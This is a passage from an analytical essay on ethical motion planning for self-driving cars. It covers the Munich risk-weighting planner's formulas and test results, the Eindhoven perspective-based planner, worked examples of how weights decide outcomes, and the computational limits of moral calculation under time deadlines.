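The rescue program treats its forecast as certain, but a car has to work with probabilities. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich shows where those probabilities come from. It appeared as a preprint in July 2022, and the journal version, published in February 2023, is based on the same five ethical principles. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), repeats the formulas with one important change.

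The planner generates trajectories by combining a range of sideways positions on the road with a range of final speeds and computing a smooth path to each combination. Every path covers the next two seconds. In preliminary tests, longer paths took more computing time without clearly improving the driving. According to Cosmos' *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill*, which quotes Geisslinger, the planner chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second.

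A neural network then predicts where each other road user will be at every tenth of a second. Each prediction is a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the most likely position. The collision probability p is roughly the share of that distribution that overlaps the space the car plans to occupy, so any error in the forecast directly affects the sum of harms.

The planner estimates harm from the sudden change of speed that a collision would cause. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is

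Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction divides that speed between them according to mass, so that the lighter one suffers most of the change. If a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle, her speed changes by about 47 kilometres an hour and the car's by about 3.

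A second formula converts this change into a harm H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with Δv. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle the impact strikes.

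H is the probability that a collision causes at least a serious injury, defined as level 3 or higher on a standard six-level medical scale. Multiplying H by p gives the probability that the road user will be in a collision and suffer such an injury. The sum over all road users is therefore an expected number of serious injuries, which is easier to interpret than an abstract total of harm. It is also much narrower than the utilitarian's total of well-being, because a badly broken thigh and a death each count as one serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

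Geisslinger also had to make moral choices about how to use the crash data. In the records, a crash on the driver's side is worse than the same crash on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is always occupied. Geisslinger treats this as a bias and makes the two sides equal. A strict utilitarian would keep the difference, since hitting the driver's side causes more harm on average. The planner cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle, so it counts a full coach as one road user, just like a van with only a driver.

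Each trajectory has a value of p × H for every road user at every time step. The planner takes each road user's highest value across the time steps as their risk, R, because adding the values would count the same possible collision many times.

The planner uses a trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk only as a last resort. This limit can, for example, stop a car from overtaking a cyclist if it can stay behind her instead. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit, and say society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. When harm is unavoidable, however, every trajectory may exceed the limit, and the planner then has to choose by comparing risks.

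### Four principles in one cost

The planner compares risks using four terms. For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ and harms H₁ to Hₙ, they are:

- **Sum:** J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the utilitarian term, which the researchers call the Bayes principle.
- **Equality:** J_E = the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- **Maximin:** J_M = (the largest H)^γ. This term ignores the probability of a collision.
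- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where r is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that measures how far a road user is responsible for the danger.

Harms are usually much larger numbers than risks, because a collision is usually unlikely, so Geisslinger uses the exponent γ, which is at least 1, to shrink the maximin term to a similar size. The term still depends partly on probability, since H is the probability of a serious injury once a collision happens.

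In the thesis, the complete risk cost is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

and the weights w determine how much each principle matters.

Geisslinger uses simple choices between two options to show why he combines the principles. In one example, the first option is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm, while the second gives one of them a 10 percent chance of a slight injury and puts the other in no danger. Equality alone favours the first option, because both people then have the same risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, which is that a rule based only on equality can favour making people worse off without helping anyone.

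The responsibility term reduces the weight the planner gives to the risk faced by someone who caused the danger. A cyclist who breaks a traffic rule might have an r of 0.5, which halves the weight of her risk in the sum. Drivers also get a small r because their vehicles are heavy and dangerous to others. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the term will discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars in the knowledge that the cars will stop. But they admit that the software may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

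The thesis divides w_B J_R by n before subtracting it, but the preprint does not. Suppose there are three road users and the cyclist's r is 0.5. In the preprint's formula, her risk is added with a weight of 1/3 and subtracted with a weight of 1/2, so its net weight is −1/6. Based on these two terms alone, the car would lower its cost by endangering her. The preprint's text rules out any such result, so the missing division may be a slip in the printed formula. With the thesis's formula, her net weight is +1/6, half of what it would be if she had obeyed the rules. The thesis also warns about the danger of a negative weight.

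### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from Europe, the United States and China. They gave the tested principles equal weights, but only as an example. The tests provide no evidence for the responsibility term, which the researchers left out because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

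Researchers compared the combined planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and with one that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks that each planner produced were much lower for other people under the combined planner than under the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, and were similar for the car itself. The advantage was smaller when measured by injuries in simulated crashes, where the two planners caused about the same total harm to other road users.

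For his thesis, Geisslinger replaced the equal weights with weights from an online survey. Participants chose between pairs of options in which two people faced different chances of different harms. The weights averaged 0.53 for the sum, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin across the 247 people whose answers he used. He advertised the survey mainly on social media, and most participants were men in their twenties, so the averages do not represent the public.

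He also tested planners that used only one principle. The table shows the harm from all simulated crashes, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user:

| What the planner minimises | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of risks | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risks | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
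| Greatest harm (maximin) | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combination, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

(The vulnerable users are included in "all other road users".)

These are good results for utilitarian aggregation. The planner that used only the sum caused the least total harm and less than half as much harm to vulnerable people as the selfish planner. Adding equality and maximin barely changed the outcome. It reduced harm to vulnerable people by another 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. Most of the protection for pedestrians and cyclists therefore came from including their risks in the sum.

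Equality alone protected vulnerable people best, but mainly by shifting harm to the car and its occupants. Maximin alone caused almost as much total harm as ignoring risk. It reduced the harm to vulnerable people, but they still fared worse than under the selfish planner. Maximin probably performed poorly because it gives a remote chance of a terrible collision as much weight as a near certainty.

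The small differences in the table may be due to chance, since there were few crashes and 0.31 is less than a third of one worst-case injury. The scenarios are also much harder than normal traffic. Many were designed to be dangerous, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on scenarios of this kind solved only 36 percent in one round and 50 percent in the next.

### Whose risk goes into the sum?

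The Munich planner uses the same collision probability for both parties to a crash. In their Eindhoven study of February 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues object that road users may have very different information. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may have the exact paths of both vehicles while the other driver is unaware of the car. The Eindhoven planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. It can minimise the car's own risk ("egoistic"), everyone else's ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective").

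Collective planning reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The size of the reduction depended on how uncertain the other road users were about the car's plans. Altruistic planning gave the worst overall result. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than collective planning did. This fits the utilitarian view that the people in the car should count exactly as much as everyone else.

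Taking other people into account did not always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car's movements well. When they were less sure what the car would do, it slowed down and joined the traffic behind them.

However, 547 of the 683 scenarios were variations on a single artificial T-junction, and only 65 came from recorded traffic. The percentages measure the risk costs that the planners were designed to minimise, not crashes or injuries. The other vehicles also never reacted to the car, so the simulation left out one danger of an unpredictable car in real traffic, which is that it startles people into braking or swerving.

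The collective cost also has a theoretical problem. A collision between a car and a cyclist is one event, so it has one probability in a utilitarian expected total. The collective cost instead averages the car's estimate with the uncertainty the car attributes to the cyclist, which mixes how dangerous the car is with how predictable it seems. Unpredictability matters, but a utilitarian would normally count it through its effects, such as a higher chance that the cyclist panics and falls.

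Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This seems inconsistent with the planner's harm formula, which gives the lighter party the larger change of speed and treats unprotected people separately. Their criticism about uncertainty is stronger, because the planner does not model what other people know about the car.

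### Critics of the mixture

The university presented the Munich planner as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices (TUM, 2023). Six months after the journal article appeared, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

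Maximin seems out of context in the Munich planner. Rawls proposed it for comparing people's life prospects under the basic institutions of a society, which shape their whole lives, whereas the planner uses it to compare possible injuries over two seconds of driving.

Geisslinger can accept that the principles conflict, since he designed his two-option cases to show it. He sees the conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, so that each limits the excesses of the others. But the combination settles a conflict only once somebody has chosen the weights. In a similar dispute in medical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed a short list of principles for doctors, and Bernard Gert and his colleagues objected that the list gives no guidance when the principles disagree. Kirchmair and Paulo cite books from both sides.

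They have since written a book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. In a review titled *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) writes that they argue the public has to decide whom these cars should save. If the cars use a planner like the one from Munich, much of that decision will consist of choosing weights.

### One emergency, three answers

Suppose a car carrying one occupant comes up too fast behind a cyclist. It has three options, and every number here is invented:

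- **Option A** is to brake in its lane. There is a 20 percent chance of a collision, with a harm of 0.9 to the cyclist and 0.05 to the occupant.
- **Option B** is to swerve towards oncoming traffic. There is a 25 percent chance of hitting another car, with a harm of 0.4 each to the occupant and the other motorist, and a 5 percent chance of still hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.8.
- **Option C** is to steer into a barrier. The occupant has a 90 percent chance of a harm of 0.3, and nobody else is in danger.

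Multiplying probability by harm gives each person's risk:

| Option | Cyclist | Occupant | Motorist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B: swerve | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| C: barrier | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

Utilitarian aggregation picks A, which has the lowest total. The Munich terms, with γ set to 1 and responsibility left out, give the following costs:

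| Option | Sum (total ÷ 3) | Equality | Maximin | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake | 0.063 | 0.120 | 0.900 | 1.083 |
| B: swerve | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.800 | 0.920 |
| C: barrier | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.570 |

The equality costs come from comparing the three people's risks in pairs. For option A, the differences are 0.17, 0.18 and 0.01, which average 0.12. Option B has the lowest equality cost because its risks are most alike. Option C has the lowest maximin cost because its worst possible injury is mildest. C also has the lowest total cost under equal weights, because the maximin costs are much larger than the others and differ most between the options.

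Different weights can make any of the three options win:

| Weights (sum / equality / maximin) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 / 0 / 0.04 | 0.097 | 0.109 | 0.098 | A |
| 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.136 | 0.147 | B |
| 0.53 / 0.12 / 0.35 (survey) | 0.363 | 0.327 | 0.174 | C |

The car, the people and the forecasts are the same in every row, so only the weights determine who faces the danger. In the first row, the car brakes behind the cyclist, but it would drive into the barrier if the weight of maximin rose from 0.04 to 0.05 and the weight of the sum fell to 0.95.

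With equal weights, raising the exponent γ from 1 to 9 lowers the maximin cost of option B from 0.8 to about 0.13, and the program chooses B. If γ stayed at 1, a maximum acceptable risk of 0.2 for any one person would also lead the program to choose B. That limit would rule out C, where the occupant's risk is 0.27, and B has a lower combined cost than A.

Maximin also makes the choice sensitive to remote possibilities. Option B has a maximin cost of 0.8 only because there is a 5 percent chance of hitting the cyclist. The cost would still be 0.8 if that chance were one in a million, but if it were exactly zero, the cost would drop to 0.4 and equal weights would pick B instead of C. Since a bell curve never reaches zero, programmers have to set a probability below which the planner ignores a collision.

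Dividing the sum by the number of road users causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the car also detects three pedestrians on the pavement, and none of the options endangers them. With the weights in the first row, the cost of A is now 0.066 and that of C is 0.055, so the car steers into the barrier. The pedestrians change the decision because they raise the number of road users from three to six, which halves the sum term but leaves the maximin term unchanged. This violates separability, the principle from Harsanyi's third argument that people unaffected by a choice should have no bearing on it.

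The same division affects ordinary driving, where the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. If every road user faces a risk of 0.001, the average is 0.001 whether there are two of them or twenty. The equality and maximin principles also give the same result in both cases, provided the possible injuries are the same. The planner would therefore accept the same risk to each of twenty people as to each of two to save a second of travel time, although the expected number of injuries is ten times as high. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of road users so that the same weights will work on empty and crowded roads. Without the division, the planner would count the full risk to all twenty people, but in heavy traffic the sum could become so large that the other principles hardly mattered.

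## Whether the calculation can finish in time

A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. On a dry road, where braking can take about 7 metres per second off its speed every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car can wait at most 88 milliseconds before it brakes. If it waits any longer, it hits her, and the speed of the impact climbs quickly:

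| Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (the car stops 1.2 metres short) |
| 100 milliseconds | 6 km/h |
| 200 milliseconds | 17 km/h |
| 500 milliseconds | 32 km/h |
| 1 second | 48 km/h |

These figures hold only if the brakes reach full force instantly. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, so the true margin is smaller.

Only some current driving software meets the limit. The system in *Beyond Planning* has a cycle of 50 milliseconds, so it usually reacts in time. But if a pedestrian appears just after the sensors have read the scene, the system can't detect them until the next reading, which can bring the delay close to 100 milliseconds. DriveVA typically needs 1.5 seconds for a plan, and REINS needs 1.6 seconds for a new rule. In either case the car would travel more than 20 metres in that time, well beyond its stopping distance.

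Large models are getting faster, however. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and can produce text. The model reasons briefly about the scene before planning a path, and NVIDIA reports that this took 99 milliseconds in road tests. That is fast enough for most driving but 11 milliseconds too slow for the pedestrian above, unless a simpler braking system runs alongside it.

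A machine can use only part of each cycle to add up harms. The system in *Beyond Planning* has at most 34 milliseconds after perception to forecast, compare options and issue the command.

### From single actions to plans

Whether the sum can be computed in those 34 milliseconds depends on the hardware and on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Complexity theory measures this growth in steps instead of seconds, because a faster computer still has to take the same steps. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

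*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) applies this theory to the main families of moral theory. It begins with a machine that has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reports how good the outcome of any action would be. To find the best of n listed actions, the machine looks up each one and keeps the best so far. Stenseke's procedure takes 3 + 5n steps, or 5,003 steps for 1,000 actions. If each outcome has several values to add up, such as the harms to several people, the work grows with the number of actions times the number of values, so the problem is still tractable.

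Combinations of actions are a different matter, because the value of a combination need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Braking may be safe and steering may be safe, while doing both at once makes the car skid. The machine then has to look up every combination separately, and n actions form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Order can matter too, since a car that brakes and then steers ends up in a different place from one that steers and then brakes. The number of ordered plans grows even faster, roughly in line with the factorial of n:

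| Actions available | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Even a machine that checked a billion combinations a second would need 13 days for 50 actions and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke, who illustrates the point with ingredients at a salad bar, prints 37 billion years for 60, which must be a slip.)

Adding up harms across people does not cause this growth. A machine that followed maximin would have to look through just as many plans. The calculation takes a long time because there are so many plans, and the utilitarian sum is only one quick operation at the end of each.

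The result also assumes that knowing the value of one combination doesn't help predict the value of another. On a road it usually does, since a path ten centimetres further left is about equally dangerous. And if two sequences of actions bring the car to the same place at the same speed and moment, with everyone else in the same position, a planner can merge them and calculate what follows only once. With this method, called dynamic programming, the planner evaluates each possible situation instead of each sequence, and there are often far fewer situations. But a situation includes the position and speed of every road user nearby. If each of five road users can be in any of 100 states, there are ten billion situations.

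### Adding is cheap and forecasting is not

A real machine must work out for itself what each action would lead to. A standard tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and every effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Stenseke draws one for the trolley problem with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether the operators are under stress, whether a trolley has run away and whether somebody pulls the lever. A program can use the network to calculate, for example, how likely the five people are to be in danger on a rainy holiday.

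Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 combinations, but 50 have about 10¹⁵. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in a tractable number of steps. Almost all computer scientists believe that no tractable method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate calculation is also NP-hard.

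Both proofs concern networks of any shape, but many particular networks are easy to solve. In a simple chain, where each event has one cause and one effect, the work grows with n × v², where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. For 50 yes-or-no variables, that is about 200 steps. Approximate answers can also be computed efficiently for networks without extreme probabilities, such as those very close to zero. Road emergencies fit that condition poorly because they begin with unlikely events, such as a child running out between parked cars.

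Forecasting becomes even harder when the machine sees only part of the scene and has to act repeatedly. Stenseke reports that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is then PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only moderate memory, but every known method can take exponential time. If the number of steps has no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Other people also react to the machine and try to guess what it will do. One way to model this is to give the machine several theories about each person, each of which includes that person's theories about the machine, and so on. With four theories at each of four levels, the machine has to solve 256 planning problems, in each of which it can observe only part of the situation. People seem to manage with much less reasoning than this. Stenseke cites an analysis of many experimental games in which players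 reasoned about 1.5 levels deep on average.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 trajectories, predicts the movements of 10 road users once, and checks each trajectory against each of them at 30 time steps. That makes

1,000 × 10 × 30 = 300,000 evaluations.

If one evaluation takes 100 nanoseconds, a single processor core finishes all the evaluations in 30 milliseconds, and several cores in parallel finish them in a few milliseconds. Adding up the results takes well under a millisecond.

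Now suppose instead that the car chooses among 5 manoeuvres at each of 10 steps, and that each of 4 road users can respond in 3 ways every time. One step has 5 × 3⁴ = 405 possible outcomes, so ten steps have

405¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁶ branches.

At a billion branches a second, the calculation would take almost four billion years. The first planner is fast because it assumes, like the simulations of the Munich and Eindhoven planners, that nobody reacts to the car. The sum of harms is the same in both cases.

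Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which follows if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer to every problem, however large. He accepts that intractable problems can be harmless when they are small, and that an analysis of a self-driving car is of little use unless it starts from what that car can do. Complexity classes also describe how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, not how long a particular problem takes. A planner may solve a small intractable problem in a millisecond and still miss its deadline on a large tractable one.

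### Are duties or virtues any faster?

Many researchers in machine ethics assume that a machine can follow duties with less computing than it needs to weigh consequences. The published results appear to conflict. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that hedonism, which judges acts by pleasure, is less complex than either consequentialism or duty-based ethics, and that the latter two fall into equivalent classes. But Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, found large differences. They asked how hard it is to check whether a finished plan is permissible under various principles:

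| Principle | What the machine has to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Is any action in the plan bad in itself? | Linear |
| Do no harm | Could leaving out some of the actions have prevented a harm? | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Among other things, is a harm a means to the goal? | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Could any other plan have led to a better final state? | PSPACE-complete |
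| Asimov's first law | Could any other plan have prevented any of the harms? | PSPACE-complete |

(Isaac Asimov's fictional law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing.)

For a co-NP-complete problem, the machine can reject a plan after finding one counterexample, but it may have to check every possible counterexample before approving one. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million sets of actions that the machine might have left out. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still.

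The utilitarian check is so hard because it must compare a plan with everything else the machine could have done. Lindner and colleagues prove this by constructing a case in which a simple plan earns one point of utility, and the machine can earn a second point only by solving an arbitrary planning puzzle. The simple plan is therefore permissible exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a quick way to check permissibility would also quickly determine whether any given planning puzzle has a solution.

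The duty-based check is quick because people have already made the moral judgments. In one of the researchers' examples, the only way to stop a trolley is to push a man off a footbridge onto the track. The researchers gave pushing a value of −1 by hand, and gave pulling a lever in the standard trolley case a value of 0, so the machine only has to read these values. A utilitarian machine would be just as quick if somebody gave it a short list of plans and their totals.

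The principles that forbid causing harm, or using it as a means, have no such advantage, because to apply them the machine has to work out what would have happened otherwise. With Asimov's law, the machine can do all that computing and still get no guidance. In the trolley case the law forbids every option, because a different choice would have saved whoever dies.

Following a duty also takes a lot of computation when the machine has to work out what the duty requires. Stenseke considers the golden rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you". If the machine takes other people's preferences into account, the work grows with the product of the numbers of actions, preferences and other people. This calculation is much like the utilitarian sum and again assumes the machine knows how each action would affect everyone. A more ambitious duty is to follow whatever rules would be best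 if everybody followed them. Working out those rules resembles finding an equilibrium in game theory, a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a certain total benefit is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Virtue-based ethics moves most of the computing into training. A machine that has learned to respond well to a kind of situation may need very little time to respond to the next one. For this family Stenseke therefore asks how many examples a machine needs to learn from. One standard formula gives the number as

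n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

where |H| is the number of rules the machine might learn, ε is the error rate it may have afterwards and δ is the acceptable chance that training fails. With a million possible rules and both ε and δ at 1 percent, about 1,840 examples are enough. But suppose a situation has just 30 yes-or-no features and any way of sorting such situations into good and bad might be the right one. The formula then asks for about 74 billion examples.

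Designers avoid this by restricting the rules a machine can learn, which requires assumptions about what good conduct looks like. The formula also applies only if one of the available rules is correct and new situations resemble the training examples. Even then, finding the right rule among the candidates can be NP-hard. A quick response in an emergency may therefore depend on an enormous amount of earlier work, and rare emergencies provide few examples to learn from.

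In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius measured computing time in a simulation of ten situations, each with several possible actions whose outcomes had random values between −40 and +40. The programs had to learn these values by trying the actions. One consequentialist program tried every action and from then on searched its records for the best. Another settled for the first action with a good enough outcome. A hybrid program also tried every action, but then stored the best one as a rule for each situation.

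Across 300 decisions, the program that settled for good enough was much faster than the one that searched, but its outcomes were worse. The hybrid matched the searching program's outcomes in a twentieth of the computing steps. Stenseke and Balkenius see this as a sign of how efficient duty-based rules can be.

But none of the three programs was purely duty-based, and the hybrid's rules are stored results of consequentialist calculations. The experiment shows that retrieving a stored answer takes less computation than working it out again. Storing answers works here because the same ten situations recur, whereas an emergency may be unlike anything the machine has stored. The programs also learned by trying bad actions, and a car cannot safely learn that way around pedestrians.

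Reynolds's findings need not contradict those of Lindner and colleagues, because Reynolds compared ways of evaluating actions, while Lindner and colleagues checked finished plans that already had moral labels. The amount of computation depends less on the type of moral theory than on how much moral evaluation and prediction the machine still has to do when the emergency begins.

### The argument from the halting problem

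Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that no amount of computing power would be enough. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run for ever. This prediction task is known as the halting problem.

Passamonti applies it to machines that infer moral principles from data and then reason with them. He reduces moral questions to the form "Does action x have moral property P?" He adds, based on a psychological theory of how people make moral judgements, that the answer must be consistent with all the machine's earlier moral commitments. The machine therefore has to examine its own reasoning, and nobody can know in advance that this process will end. His example is a military drone that may fail to decide between its options. He concludes that such machines cannot be moral agents, because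 a moral agent must always be able to reach a decision.

Turing's theorem is too weak to support this. It rules out a single test that can tell whether any given program will finish, but engineers can still write particular programs that they can prove will finish. A planner that runs 300,000 evaluations from a fixed list and then picks the lowest total has to finish. So does any program with a timer that interrupts it and applies the brakes. For this reason, engineers who write safety-critical software often avoid loops without a fixed limit and calculate the longest time a program could take.

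Requiring consistency does not change this in simple cases. If the commitments are a finite list of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", a program can test them by trying every combination of true and false. Thirty basic statements have about a billion combinations, so the test may be slow, but it always ends. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure settles every case in a richer language that also allows unrestricted use of "all" and "some". The argument therefore has some force against a machine that reasons in such a language without a time limit.

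Passamonti could reply that if a timer cuts off the machine's calculation, the machine has acted without answering the moral question. This may affect whether the machine counts as a moral agent, but the car will still brake in time. Human drivers also often brake before reaching any moral conclusion.

### Cheaper forecasts and interruptible searches

Every way of getting a good enough answer by the deadline gives up some guarantee. The simplest is to plan fewer steps ahead. In the example with reacting road users, planning two steps ahead produces 405² = 164,025 branches, fewer than the 300,000 evaluations of the simpler planner. But the machine is no longer guaranteed to detect a danger that arises at the third step, such as a lorry in the car's path after it swerves to avoid a cyclist.

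Another method is to simulate a random sample of possible futures instead of all of them. The error shrinks as the sample grows, but a small sample easily misses rare events. If a collision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a sample of 1,000 futures will contain no collision 37 percent of the time. The program will then put the risk at zero and leave the collision's harm out of the sum.

A search can also keep a usable answer ready at every moment. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named such methods "anytime algorithms" in 1988. A car might start with full braking in its lane as its provisional answer, then evaluate other trajectories one at a time and change its answer whenever it finds one with lower expected harm. When time runs out, it follows the best trajectory it has found, which by its own estimates is never worse than braking.

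At the speed assumed above, evaluating one trajectory takes 30 microseconds and evaluating all 1,000 takes 30 milliseconds. If the car examines them in random order, it needs only 60, or less than 2 milliseconds, for a 95 percent chance of finding one of the best 5 percent. But a trajectory in the best 5 percent can still do serious harm. If only one of the 1,000 misses everybody, the first 60 will include it just 6 percent of the time.

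An anytime search therefore isn't guaranteed to find the lowest total on the list. It also makes the order of the list morally important. Programmers will naturally put promising trajectories first, and if only the last trajectory would have spared a person, that person may be hit because the search stopped before reaching it.

Some planning methods must be given their time limit at the start and produce nothing useful if interrupted. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make these interruptible. The machine runs the method with a limit of 1 millisecond, then starts again with 2, then 4, then 8, and keeps the latest finished answer. If it is interrupted just before the end of the 8-millisecond run, almost 15 milliseconds have passed and it has the answer from the 4-millisecond run. Reaching a given quality this way takes at most four times as long as running the original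 method once with the right limit. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 40 centimetres further during a 40-millisecond calculation than during a 10-millisecond one.

### When to stop calculating

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment but does not determine which moment is best. Russell and Eric Wefald proposed an answer in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991): a machine should go on calculating only while the expected improvement in its action is worth more than the delay costs. In terms of harm, the net value of a further calculation is

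N = H₀ − H₁ − D

where H₀ is the expected harm of the action the machine would take now, H₁ is the expected harm of the action it would take after the calculation, and D is the additional harm caused by the delay. If no available calculation has a positive N, the machine should act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking now has an expected harm of 0.20. Another 50 milliseconds of forecasting has a 10 percent chance of revealing a swerve with an expected harm of 0.10. If it reveals none, the car will brake. So H₁ is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.19. If the delay adds 0.02, N is −0.01 and the car should brake at once. If the chance of finding the swerve were 40 percent, H₁ would be 0.16, N would be +0.02 and the car should keep calculating.

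A calculation that cannot change the action does not help the decision, however much it improves the estimates. If swerving is clearly worse than braking, the machine does not need to calculate exactly how much worse.

A car can often reduce D by braking while it calculates. The car then slows down while its forecast improves, so the delay does much less harm than the table at the start of this section suggests. The delay still does some harm, because tyres have limited grip, and a car that is braking as hard as it can has little left for steering.

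Calculating N also takes time. The machine would first have to decide whether N is worth calculating, that decision would need its own calculation, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoid this regress by using quick estimates of N. Their program evaluates one calculation at a time, on the assumption that the machine will act immediately afterwards.

With this shortcut, the program is no longer guaranteed to stop calculating at the best moment, because some calculations are useful only together. Suppose a car can safely change lanes only if the other lane is clear both ahead and behind. Checking one direction alone cannot show that the change is safe, so the program gives each check a value of zero. The car then brakes without making either check, even though making both might have revealed a way to avoid everyone.

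Russell and Devika Subramanian suggested in 1995 that engineers should compare whole programs instead of individual decisions. They called a program bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same computer would do better on average in the kinds of situation it will meet. Designers can then compare stopping rules in advance, with no deadline, so the car doesn't have to calculate whether working out when to stop is worth the time. This doesn't guarantee a good result in any single emergency, since the program with the best average may still do badly when somebody steps into the road.

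## What the machine cannot know before it acts

In the earlier example of a car closing too fast on a cyclist, braking had the lowest expected harm, at 0.19, against 0.24 for swerving and 0.27 for steering into a barrier. Those totals depend on who is nearby, how each person will move, how likely a collision is, how badly it would hurt them and how far ahead harms are counted. The example supplied the numbers, but a real car has to estimate them from sensor readings, and if its estimates are wrong, it can choose the wrong action even when it adds them up correctly.

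### How wrong a number has to be

If the car brakes, a collision would do a harm of 0.9 to the cyclist and 0.05 to the occupant, so the total is 0.95 times the probability of that collision. The example put the probability at 0.20. Above about 0.253 the total passes 0.24, and the sum favours swerving into the path of oncoming traffic. (The tipping point is about 0.256 if only the cyclist's risk rises and the occupant's stays at 0.01.) Other estimates have tipping points too:

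| Estimate | Value in the example | Swerving wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist when braking | 0.20 | above 0.253 |
| Chance of hitting the other car when swerving | 0.25 | below 0.188 |
| Harm to each person if the two cars collide | 0.40 | below 0.30 |
| Harm to the cyclist when braking | 0.90 | (no possible value) |

Some errors are harmless, as the last row shows. Even if a collision were certain to do the cyclist the greatest possible harm, braking would total only 0.21. An error that doubles every risk is also harmless, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. An error is dangerous only if it affects one option more than another.

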